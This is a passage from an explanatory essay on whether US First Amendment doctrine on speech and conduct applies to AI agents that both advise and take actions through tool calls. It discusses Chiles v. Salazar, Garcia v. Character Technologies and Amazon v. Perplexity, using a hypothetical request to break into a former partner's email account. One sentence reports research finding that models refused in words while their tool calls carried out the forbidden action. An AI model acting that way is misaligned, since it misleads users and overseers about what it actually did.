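# Speech, conduct and AI agents: applying the legal line to systems that both advise and act

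## What changes when a system that gives advice can also act

American law distinguishes between explaining how to do something and doing it. In most circumstances, the First Amendment's protection of free speech keeps the government from punishing someone for publishing a book on how burglars defeat locks, but it does not protect someone who breaks into a house. Many kinds of help fall between the two, and courts have developed tests for when words are so closely connected to a crime that they lose protection.

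Early chatbots seemed to belong on the speech side of this division because they could only answer. An AI agent is an AI system that can both answer in text and use software tools to carry out tasks, such as sending messages, running code, logging in to accounts and making payments. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of an agent that names the best train from Paris to London and also books the ticket. According to *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), an overview by the law firm Baker McKenzie, rules on content still apply to agents, but so do the laws of agency, contract, tort and computer access, which legislators and judges built to govern action. How an agent acts partly determines whether the old tests for separating words from deeds can be used to decide which requests it should answer freely and which it should refuse.

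### From text to action

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop", in a workshop that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) attended. The model here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the loop into five steps:

1. The application around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes. A weather tool, for instance, takes a location.
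2. The model writes a reply. If the task needs a tool, the reply contains a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The application reads the call and runs the matching code.
4. The application sends the output back to the model, again as text.
5. The model writes a final answer or a further tool call, and in the second case the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model can describe sending an email, but only a tool can send one.

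Advice and action therefore leave the model in the same form. A sample reply in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contains a sentence telling the user that the model will check the weather in San Francisco, followed by a call to a weather tool with San Francisco as its input. The user reads the sentence and the software runs the call. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models likewise write everything in one chat format. Their *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes labels called channels that mark text as reasoning, a tool call or an answer for the user.

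Whether a model's text leads to an action depends on the software that handles it. On the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a developer described a malfunction in a thread called *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. The developer's agent searched a user manual, and its first few tool calls worked. Then the model put a similar call in the wrong channel, and the software failed to recognise it, displayed the raw text as the final answer and stopped. A code sample in OpenAI's guide includes an email tool that prints the address and message on the developer's screen, sends nothing, and reports the status "sent". A model connected to that tool would produce exactly the same text as if it were connected to a working mail server.

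A draft and a sent email differ in what the text is connected to. A model can still treat the two differently, because its input includes the list of tools, which gives it some information about which of its words the software will run. Anthropic also trains its models on many successful uses of particular tools, and a developer could in principle train a model to be more careful with a tool call than with an explanation. Training a model to refuse in prose may not be enough, since *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found models that refused in words while their tool calls carried out the forbidden action.

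Not every tool call is an action in the legally relevant sense. Anthropic's documentation separates actions with side effects, such as sending an email or updating a record, from calls that only fetch information. An assistant that looks up a statute before answering has made a tool call, but it has done little more than a librarian would. A rule that treated every tool call as conduct would cover much harmless research.

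The software that runs the call may also belong to someone other than the company that made the model. Most tools run in the application developer's code, but Anthropic runs some, including web search, on its own servers. According to Aalto University's course text *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, the surrounding application is responsible for deciding whether a call is valid before running it. The model can therefore refuse to write a call, or the application can refuse to run it.

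### What the state may forbid and what a company may refuse

Arguments about AI and free speech tend to confuse what the state may punish or forbid with what an AI system should refuse to do. The First Amendment answers the first question in part, but not the second, because it restricts governments, not private parties.

The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private nonprofit ran the public access television channels in Manhattan. Two producers made a film critical of it, and after a later dispute it suspended them from its services. They sued, claiming it had restricted their access because of what the film said. The Court held, five to four, that the nonprofit was not a state actor, even though New York City had chosen it to run the channels and the state regulated it heavily. A private body counts as the state only in a few situations,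 such as when it exercises a power that governments have traditionally and exclusively held. On the same reasoning, an AI company that trains its assistant to refuse lawful questions does not violate users' First Amendment rights. Other laws and the company's contracts may still bind it, as the Court noted of the nonprofit.

When a law restricts speech because of its message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies this test to laws that regulate a chatbot's message and observes that such laws rarely survive it. Narrow categories of speech, such as incitement and true threats, fall outside the protection. If a legislature banned assistants from explaining how to recover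 a lost email account, the law would probably face strict scrutiny, assuming that a chatbot's answers count as speech. A company could adopt the same ban as an internal policy without facing any constitutional test. OpenAI did something similar when it trained the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice.

The First Amendment may even protect the company's refusal. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares such refusals to social media platforms' decisions to remove posts, which the Supreme Court has suggested are expressive. If the analogy holds, a law ordering an assistant to answer could raise First Amendment problems. But the chapter adds that conduct counts as expressive only if someone intends it to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and that it is reasonable to doubt moderation guidelines do this.

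The fact that the law protects an answer is therefore a poor argument that an assistant must give it. American courts protect dangerous information partly because they distrust officials who would choose what people may read. That worry has less force against a private company when people can ask elsewhere, though it regains some force if a handful of companies come to supply most of the answers. The law also matters to refusal because it offers worked-out distinctions between informing someone and taking part in what they do. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article that relies on the law more directly. In it, Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors propose that developers build agents for high-stakes settings that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal settles little about advice until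 someone has worked out when advice becomes illegal.

### The basic terms of liability

Liability can be criminal or civil, and the same event can lead to both. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and a conviction can bring prison. In a civil case an injured person sues, usually for money or for a court order that stops the harm. Most civil claims about AI agents fall under tort, the law of wrongs that do not depend on a contract. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which a person is also liable for giving substantial assistance or encouragement to someone else's breach of duty. Under a recent California statute, AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie's overview notes that other defences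 remain available, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

A crime normally requires an act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea (or, in some contexts, scienter). Depending on the offence, this may be purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by honest mistake has performed the act required for theft but lacks the mens rea. AI systems fit this scheme badly because, as Krook points out, the law does not recognise them as having minds.

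In criminal law, the principal is the person who commits the offence, and an accomplice is someone who intentionally helps or encourages it. English law calls the accomplice an accessory. In Krook's summary, an accessory must assist or encourage the crime (the conduct element) and intend to do so (the mental element). Prosecutors can charge an accessory as if he or she were the principal. In the law of agency, "principal" means the person on whose behalf an agent acts, as a landlord is the principal of a letting agent. A user who instructs an AI agent resembles a principal in this second sense, whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

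### Dana's request and its lawful twin

Dana has fallen out with a former business partner and asks an AI assistant about getting into the partner's email account. The assistant can help in four degrees: it can explain (give general information), tailor (make a plan for this case), prepare (produce something ready to use) or execute (perform the act itself). In the lawful version of this example, the account belongs to Dana's own firm and Dana has authority to open it.

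| Degree of help | The partner's account | The lawful twin | What Dana must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | What computer-crime law forbids and, in general terms, how account recovery works | The same information | Everything |
| Tailor | A plan for getting into this partner's account | A plan for reopening this account through the firm's email provider | Produce what the plan needs and carry it out |
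| Prepare | A draft message in which Dana poses as someone else | A draft recovery request in Dana's own name | Send the message and log in |
| Execute | The assistant sends the message and logs in | The assistant sends the request and logs in | Nothing after giving the instruction |

With the first three degrees, any harm to the partner comes through Dana's own later choice and can be called facilitated harm. With the fourth, the assistant's act causes the harm directly. Yao draws a similar line between preparing and executing. A person who asks a model to draft an email still decides whether to send it, while an agent told to book the cheapest flight may compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the purchase without asking again. Dana's message could have the same wording whether it appears on screen as a draft or fills the body field of an email in a tool call. Some applications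 show the user each call and wait for approval, which moves the case back towards preparation because Dana again makes the final choice.

The log-in raises possible liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, lists access to a computer and lack of authorisation among the elements of a claim. An executive order of June 2026 told the Department of Justice to prioritise cases of AI-enabled hacking, including the use of AI agents to gain unlawful access to data.

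In August 2026, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered who "accesses" an account when an AI agent logs in. In the case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon complained that the AI company Perplexity's browser assistant shopped in customers' password-protected accounts, at the customers' direction, without identifying itself as an AI agent (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). A lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win. In its view, the user accesses the site, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

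If another court applied this reasoning to Dana, it would treat Dana as the one who accessed the partner's account. That would hardly make the access lawful, because Dana, unlike Amazon's customers, would be opening someone else's account. The judges also limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before them, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law for the assistant's actions. Even if Perplexity is not liable under the CFAA, whether an assistant should agree to log in for Dana is a separate question.

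In the lawful version of the case, Dana has the right to open the firm's account, so the element of missing authorisation is not met. Dana's motives would not change this, even if the aim were to gather material for a bitter lawsuit. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out the rule that people do not violate the CFAA when they use permitted access for an improper purpose.

A rule that looks only at the text of a request will have trouble telling the two versions of Dana's story apart. The deception is visible in a draft where Dana poses as someone else, but not in the general question about account recovery, and the final log-in call could be identical in both versions. The versions differ in who owns the account and who may open it, and a chatbot usually has only Dana's word for that. An agent with access to the firm's administrator records could check before logging in.

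## How US courts decide whether a law regulates speech or conduct

Many laws that forbid an activity also apply to people who take part in it only by talking. A ban on practicing medicine without a license covers surgery, and it may also cover a conversation about diet. When someone who has only talked challenges such a law, the court has to decide whether the law restricts speech or conduct in that person's case. The leading authority is now the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided 8–1 on 31 March 2026.

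### A counsellor who only talked

Kaley Chiles is a licensed mental-health counsellor in Colorado. In 2019 the state banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors. The law defined this as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. Counsellors could still offer acceptance and support to a young person exploring their identity, and assist someone undergoing gender transition. A counsellor who broke the rule risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence.

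Some of Chiles's clients wanted to reduce unwanted attractions or change their behaviour, and she wanted to help them through conversation. She prescribed no medicine and used no physical techniques, and she did not object to the state banning older methods such as electric shocks. She asked only for an order stopping Colorado from enforcing the law against her talk therapy. This is an as-applied challenge, which contests one use of a law and not the others.

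A federal trial court and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Chiles. They accepted that she offered only talk and that the law limited the words she could use. But they thought the law's main purpose was to decide which treatments licensed professionals may provide, and that it therefore regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. They applied rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, which requires only that a law be rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

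The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said that Colorado could not turn Chiles's speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. It also made no difference that the law covered conduct in other cases, because the test is whether "the law regulates speech in the case at hand", and Chiles only talked. The law also let her help a client accept a gay identity but not help a client who hoped to change it. Courts call this viewpoint discrimination and regard it as the worst kind of restriction on the content of speech.

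The Court sent the conversion therapy case back so that the lower courts could apply strict scrutiny, as Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026) explain in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*. The ruling did not disturb the ban on physical treatments. In *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech*, The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reported that the Court "struck down" the ban, which is a little too strong.

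### The two questions

Colorado also had a fallback argument. Even if the law reached some speech, the state said, it did so only incidentally, because most of what it prohibited was conduct. The Supreme Court has long accepted that laws aimed at conduct may restrict some speech along the way, and lawyers call the speech in these cases speech incident to conduct. But according to the Supreme Court, Colorado had misunderstood the doctrine. Whether a law *mostly* covers conduct is beside the point. A court should ask two questions instead, and a yes to either one generally means that strict scrutiny does not apply:

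1. Does the law restrict speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct?
2. Does the law restrict expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its message?

For the first question, the Court gave the example of speech that promotes the sale of contraband. A state can forbid an advertisement for illegal drugs without facing strict scrutiny because such speech is often part of an ordinary crime, the sale. The Court cited *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the usual source for the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct, and described the necessary link as a "close causal connection to some separately unlawful conduct". The word "separately" seems important because, without it, a state could justify any ban on speech by pointing to the illegality that the ban itself created.

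The ordinance against outdoor fires, the example for the second question, applies equally to a protester who burns a flag and a neighbour who burns leaves, because its purpose is to prevent fires, whatever the burning means. A law against burning flags as an insult to the country would be different. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court overturned a protester's conviction under a law against flag desecration because the state objected to what the burning expressed.

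Colorado's law failed on both questions. The steps Chiles's clients wanted to take were lawful, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice, so her words were not connected to any separate wrong. Whether the law applied also depended on what she said, so its reasons were related to her message.

The first question is more useful than the second to an AI company deciding what its assistant should refuse, because it can be asked about almost any request. The second concerns a legislature's reasons for passing a law, and a company looking at Dana's request has no such law to examine. On the first question, logging in to the former partner's account without permission is a separate offence under the CFAA, so a message in which Dana impersonates someone to obtain access may have the necessary connection to it. If the account belongs to Dana's own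 firm, there is no offence, and Dana is in much the same position as Chiles's clients. The Court did not say how close a "close causal connection" must be. A general explanation of account recovery could help Dana commit the offence, but it could also help thousands of people who have forgotten a password.

### The earlier cases

The second question has its roots in a case that *Chiles* does not cite, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Federal law made it a crime to destroy a card knowingly, and O'Brien argued that the burning was symbolic speech. The Court upheld the conviction. When speech and conduct are combined in one act, it said, the government may regulate the conduct if four conditions hold:

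- The regulation is within the government's constitutional power.
- It furthers an important or substantial interest.
- That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
- The restriction on expression is no greater than the interest requires.

The Court accepted that the government needed people to keep their draft cards to run the draft, whatever a person meant by burning one. It refused to ask whether members of Congress had really wanted to punish protesters. The *O'Brien* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny, which is harder to pass than rational-basis review but easier than strict scrutiny. So a law that escapes strict scrutiny because of the second question may still have to pass intermediate scrutiny.

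*Cohen v. California* (1971) also involved a draft protest at a courthouse, but this time the protester won. California charged Paul Cohen with disturbing the peace for wearing, in a courthouse corridor, a jacket with an obscene slogan about the draft. People often disturb the peace by conduct, such as brawling at a public meeting, and the state said it was punishing conduct here too. The Court disagreed because the only "conduct" was displaying the words. Cohen's jacket affected people only through what they read on it, whereas O'Brien had destroyed something the government had a reason to want intact.

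In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a California law required certain pregnancy clinics to post notices telling low-income patients that the state paid for qualifying abortions. California sought a lower level of protection for professionals' speech, but the Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category. It recognised two situations in which professionals' speech receives less protection: when a law requires professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and when a law regulates professional conduct that incidentally involves speech.

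Informed consent is the standard example of professional conduct that involves speech. The state may require a doctor to explain an operation and its risks beforehand because operating without consent would be an assault. California's notice was not tied to a procedure in this way, since clinics had to display it to every client, whether or not anyone sought, offered or performed one. In *Chiles*, Colorado and the dissent relied heavily on *NIFLA*'s remark about professional conduct, while the majority read that remark narrowly.

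The facts of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) come closest to those of an assistant advising a user who may be dangerous. A federal law bans "material support" for designated foreign terrorist organisations, including training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted, among other things, to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The government argued that the law regulated conduct, but the Court held that in this case it regulated speech, because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they told the group. The law made it a crime to teach the group a specific skill but allowed the plaintiffs to pass on general knowledge.

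The Court still upheld the ban, six to three. The majority reasoned that even training for peaceful purposes could make a group look more legitimate and free its resources for violence, and it gave considerable weight to the judgement of Congress and the executive on national security. It also stressed that people remained free to speak in the group's favour independently, because the ban covered only support given in coordination with the group or under its direction. *Chiles* describes the standard applied in *Holder* as strict scrutiny, although the majority called it only "more demanding" than *O'Brien*'s.

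*Holder* therefore shows that a state may forbid some advice even when it counts as speech. Some of the Court's distinctions fit AI assistants fairly well. Its distinction between general knowledge and a specific skill resembles the one between explaining a subject and tailoring advice to a user, and talking with a known member of a terrorist group differs from publishing an article that the member happens to read. But the Court warned that the law might be unconstitutional when applied to other speech, and much of its reasoning depended on foreign affairs, so the case gives little support for letting a state ban expert advice to anyone who might commit an ordinary crime.

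### The concurrence and the dissent

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the majority in *Chiles* but wrote separately about laws that restrict a subject without favoring a viewpoint. She considered Colorado's law an easy case because it allowed one view and prohibited the opposite one. She thought a law banning therapy that affirms a young person's identity would be just as bad. A viewpoint-neutral law, however, would raise "a different and more difficult question". The Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny of such laws when it saw no realistic danger that the government was suppressing ideas, as in a 2024 trademark case.

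Many restrictions that a legislature might place on AI assistants would be neutral in this way. A ban on explaining how to break into other people's email accounts, for example, does not favour one side of a public debate. Kagan's approach might let such a law survive more easily, but only two justices signed the concurrence. The majority opinion, which both also joined, treats strict scrutiny as the general rule for any law that restricts speech because of its content. A lower court would probably start from that rule.

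Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that treatment delivered in words is still treatment. States may regulate medical care, and in her view they should not lose that power "just because substandard care comes via speech instead of scalpel". She accepted that the law restricted Chiles's speech, but she thought the level of scrutiny should depend on the state's aim. Heightened scrutiny should apply if the state wanted to suppress an idea, but the restriction on speech was incidental if the state wanted to stop a harmful treatment that some practitioners happened to deliver by talking. Chiles could still criticise the law, write papers in favour of conversion therapy and even tell patients what she thought of it, but she could not practise it on minors.

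Jackson also objected to the weight that the majority gave to viewpoint, because standards of medical care inherently favor some views over others. She argued that a state can surely discipline a dietitian who tells an anorexic patient to eat less without also having to discipline one who gives the opposite advice. She and Colorado compared the law to malpractice suits, which also hold practitioners to a standard of care. The majority rejected the comparison because a patient who sues must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves room for protected speech. But a rule that requires an injury cannot protect patients before the advice harms them. The majority did not explain how a licensing board could step in earlier, although a rule as narrow as the one in the dietitian example might well pass strict scrutiny.

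The majority's best reply was an example from 1952, when the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. If Colorado were right, a state at that time could have prohibited counsellors from affirming their gay clients, and courts would probably have let it. Jackson answered that legislatures can change the law as the evidence changes, and that a court should be suspicious of a ban that departs from current medical opinion. But the 1952 ban would have matched medical opinion, so the second safeguard would not have helped. Both approaches therefore seem to have a serious drawback. Jackson's would allow a profession's mistakes to become law, and the majority's makes it harder to stop harmful treatment when a practitioner delivers it by talking.

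### When the same system talks and acts

*Chiles* was simple in one respect, because the counsellor only talked. The Supreme Court pointed out that she did not prescribe medication or use medical devices or physical methods. An AI product may both talk and act in one session. For example, in a state that allows software to prescribe, a health assistant might discuss a patient's insomnia, recommend a drug, send a prescription to a pharmacy and charge the patient's card. This example assumes that the assistant's answers count as speech, which the trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was not prepared to hold at an early stage of that case.

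The majority's reasoning suggests that a court should consider each part of the session separately and ask what the law restricts there. The state could not treat the discussion of insomnia as conduct merely because the same product also writes prescriptions. That would repeat Colorado's mistake of arguing from what a law covers in other cases. By the same logic, the company could not turn the prescription into protected speech by accompanying it with a good explanation.

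Prescribing is hard to classify because a prescription is made of words. The Court mentioned it alongside medical devices and physical methods without saying why. The most likely reason is that a prescription has a legal effect, because it allows a pharmacist to supply a drug that the patient could not otherwise buy. A recommendation of the same drug may use nearly the same words, but it does not change what the patient can buy. If this is right, the form of the output matters less than whether someone has given it the power to change another person's legal position.

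Payments are easier to classify. A law against taking money from someone else's account applies regardless of any message, and an ordinary card payment doesn't express an opinion. There are exceptions, such as political donations, and the Court has treated limits on those as a First Amendment matter since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), but an agent paying an electricity bill is far from that kind of case.

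Filing falls between the two. A complaint consists of argument, and the First Amendment separately protects the right to petition the government. But filing one also opens a case and forces the other side to respond. Rules about fees, deadlines and signatures apply whatever the document argues, so they fit the second question easily, while a rule about which arguments a filing may contain does not. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* asks whether lawyers could now use *Chiles* to resist discipline for telling a court, against all the evidence, that an election was stolen. The worry is probably exaggerated, because courts have long punished lawyers for misleading them and the *Chiles* majority left room for restrictions with a long history.

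The state may also be able to require a product to say more if the product can act. Courts uphold informed-consent laws because the doctor's explanation is attached to an operation that would be an assault without the patient's agreement. A law requiring an agent to state the amount and the recipient before it makes a payment looks similar, since taking the customer's money without authority would itself be wrongful. The same law would be harder to defend if it applied to a chatbot that only discusses household budgets. Even for an agent that makes payments, the argument would cover only factual statements about the payment, not the agent's general advice about money.

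Courts have begun to apply these ideas to software. RealPage sells a program that analyses rental data and recommends rents to landlords. A New York law made it illegal for landlords to set rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage relied on *Chiles* to argue that the law restricted advice. Graves and colleagues report that New York responded on the first of the two questions, arguing that the recommendations were integrally related to unlawful conduct because conspiracies to restrain trade are illegal, whereas the counselling in *Chiles* was generally legal.

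On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked that provision of the law. According to Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, she held that the recommendations were commercial speech even though software generated them. She therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which here requires a reasonable fit between the law and its goals, and thought the provision would probably fail. She called the decision a "close call". New York asked her to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage has urged her to stand by the ruling.

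The case concerned recommendations, which a landlord could still reject. Graves and colleagues note that some pricing tools can also set prices. If RealPage's program changed the advertised rents itself, the company would find it much harder to argue that the law restricted only advice, because nobody would be receiving advice. A related problem arose in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI cited *Chiles* in a suit challenging a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in areas such as employment and credit. xAI argued that the law interfered with its editorial choices in building a model. A model's assessment of a loan applicant may well be an opinion, but turning down the loan is also an action. Colorado repealed the relevant provisions in May, so the courts may never rule on the claim.

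It is also unclear how far *Chiles* protects businesses that combine a physical activity with information. Flying a drone is plainly conduct, but selling a customer the resulting map looks much more like speech. Suderman (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents such businesses, reports that on 20 April the Supreme Court declined to hear two of the firm's cases. Lower courts had upheld licensing laws that restricted the images and information that a drone-mapping service in North Carolina and a property-mapping company in California could sell. The Court's refusal to hear the cases does not mean that it agrees with those rulings. In May the drone company filed a *Petition for Rehearing* (2026), arguing that *Chiles* had strengthened its case.

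Dana's session with an agent could contain a similar mixture. Dana might ask how account recovery works, then request a plan and a draft message, and finally tell the agent to log in to the former partner's account. A law against unauthorised access covers the log-in regardless of what the agent says while doing it, and the earlier explanation keeps whatever protection it had. The plan and the draft are harder to classify because they are words that Dana could still decide not to use, but by then they may have no use except to get into the account.

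## Whether a model's words and commands count as speech

Nobody in *Chiles* doubted that the counsellor was a speaker. With an AI system, a court has to decide whether there is any speech to protect. With an agent, it has to decide this both for the output a person reads and for the output software runs. American courts have said little about chatbot answers but more about text that makes a computer do something, mostly in cases more than twenty years old.

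### What the court decided in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted to it, withdrew from ordinary life and felt he had fallen in love with a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

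In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support liability. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* describes the precedents for this argument, in which courts dismissed suits against media companies over speech that had allegedly led a young person to suicide or homicide.

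Conway made three rulings that bear on AI and speech:

- The company may rely on its users' First Amendment rights. She compared it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue for the young men who could not legally buy its beer. The chatbot has no such rights itself, because it is not a person.
- She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage".
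- The product liability claims could go ahead so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas or expressions in it.

She also threw out a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Reason reported.

Conway's reason for the second ruling was fairly narrow. The defendants had compared the chatbots to characters in video games and people on social media, both of which are media that courts protect. She replied that they had to explain *how* the output resembled protected media, which meant showing that it expresses something. She said they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", a phrase critics have often quoted since.

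Conway declined to rule so early in the case that the output of large language models is speech, but she did not rule that it isn't. Courthouse News was therefore wrong to report that she had said large language models "are not speech". The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, guessed that the defence lawyers would read her words "at this stage" as an invitation to try again once the evidence was in. The case settled in January 2026, so Conway never gave a final answer. As a trial court ruling, hers does not bind other judges, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

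### Whether speech needs a speaker

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when ChatGPT produces a sentence, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The system has no constitutional rights. Its creators did not choose the sentence, because they set out to build something that can express almost anything, including opinions they would reject. They also cannot predict what it will write, because it learned its own rules in training and those rules are too complex for people to interpret. Users did not choose the sentence either, because people ask questions to get something they did not already have in mind. Salib compares the creators to parents, who are not speaking when their child speaks. Corporate ownership does not change this, in his view, because a company's speech rights derive from those of its people.

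Conway relied on a similar idea in Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. In Barrett's first example, a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, and the algorithm carries out the platform owners' choice. In her second, a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves a language model to work out what is hateful. Barrett asked whether any human being had made an expressive choice in the second case. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of the AI tool. But Barrett left the question open, and she was discussing software that removes other people's posts, not software that writes.

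Critics reply that people do make choices about what a model writes. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) points out that an AI company selects the training data, sets the goals of alignment and designs the guardrails, and compares this to editing a newspaper. The digital rights group EFF likewise argues that judges who picture a chatbot as a speaking robot overlook the choices of its creators and users. Salib reports that Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have suggested that AI output will be the speech of the AI's creators in many common cases, while Cass Sunstein prefers to treat it as the user's.

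The editorial argument works much better for some outputs than for others. If a company trains its model to refuse a kind of request, or to take a certain line on a political dispute, people at the company chose that message in advance, as the owners of Barrett's first platform did. If the model tells Dana how email providers usually handle account recovery, quite possibly nobody at the company has ever thought about the answer. The argument also carries a risk for AI companies, because one that claims every answer as its own speech will find it harder to deny responsibility for their content.

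### The rights of readers

Another argument for protecting a model's output rests on the reader's rights. According to Barthold, the origin of a text doesn't matter, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that Americans have a right to receive information and judge it for themselves. The most useful of these cases is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted to receive the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. A federal law let the Postal Service hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a postcard confirming that he wanted it. The Court struck the requirement down because it limited the addressee's rights. On Salib's account of the law, a publisher in Beijing had no First Amendment rights, but Lamont still won. So even if Salib is right that nobody speaks through a chatbot, that alone doesn't show that the government may freely restrict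 what the chatbot writes.

Barthold also uses *Smith v. California* (1959), in which Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Supreme Court protected the bookseller even though the book had no protection. If booksellers were liable for the content of everything on their shelves, they would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. An AI company that was liable for every sentence its model wrote would probably respond similarly, by training the model to refuse more.

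Salib answers that the law protects listening, but less strongly than speaking. Americans may have a protected interest in hearing from speakers who have no rights, and AI can be a useful tool for producing one's own speech. A law that burdens either would then face a more lenient test, such as the intermediate scrutiny of *O'Brien*. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how hard it should be for a government to justify restrictions. A ban on explaining how to get into other people's email accounts would have to pass strict scrutiny on Barthold's view, but would be easier to justify on Salib's.

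EFF warns that without First Amendment protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. This seems a serious objection to the view that chatbot output has no protection at all. It is a weaker objection to Salib's position, because a ban on criticism would fail the *O'Brien* test, which requires the government's interest to be unrelated to suppressing expression.

The cases on readers' rights don't clearly settle how strong the protection should be. *Lamont* involved a law that singled out political propaganda, so it may be little help in judging a neutral restriction on technical help. Barthold also concedes that *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) is "a wash". The Court recognised that American academics had a right to receive a Belgian Marxist's ideas, but did not give him a right to come and present them in person.

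TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, urged Judge Conway to let the parties in *Garcia* develop a factual record before she tried to answer such questions. The free speech organisation FIRE asked for an immediate appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE warned that early decisions about a new medium can become defaults for decades and that Conway had presumed the output was not expressive. Waiting makes sense for questions of fact, such as how far a company shaped a particular character's lines, but less sense for whether readers have an interest in receiving intelligible text, because evidence about Character.AI would not change the answer.

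The right to receive information covers only information, however strong that right is. If Dana asks what computer-crime law forbids, Dana learns something from the answer. When an agent logs in to the former partner's account, Dana may see a confirmation afterwards, but the log-in itself conveys no information to anyone. Salib and his critics therefore have much less to disagree about over execution. A tool call is still made of words, though, and courts have already had to decide how to treat words that operate machines.

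### Computer code as speech

Programmers usually write software as source code, in a language such as C that trained people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can execute. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a matter of national security, and publishing it online generally required an export licence.

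Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method as a doctoral student at Berkeley and wanted to share it with other researchers. He described it in an academic paper, in C, and in English instructions that were a nearly word-for-word translation of the C. The State Department at first told him he needed a licence for all three. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what people could publish. The panel treated source code as expression because programmers write it for other people to read and can use it to express an idea or a method.

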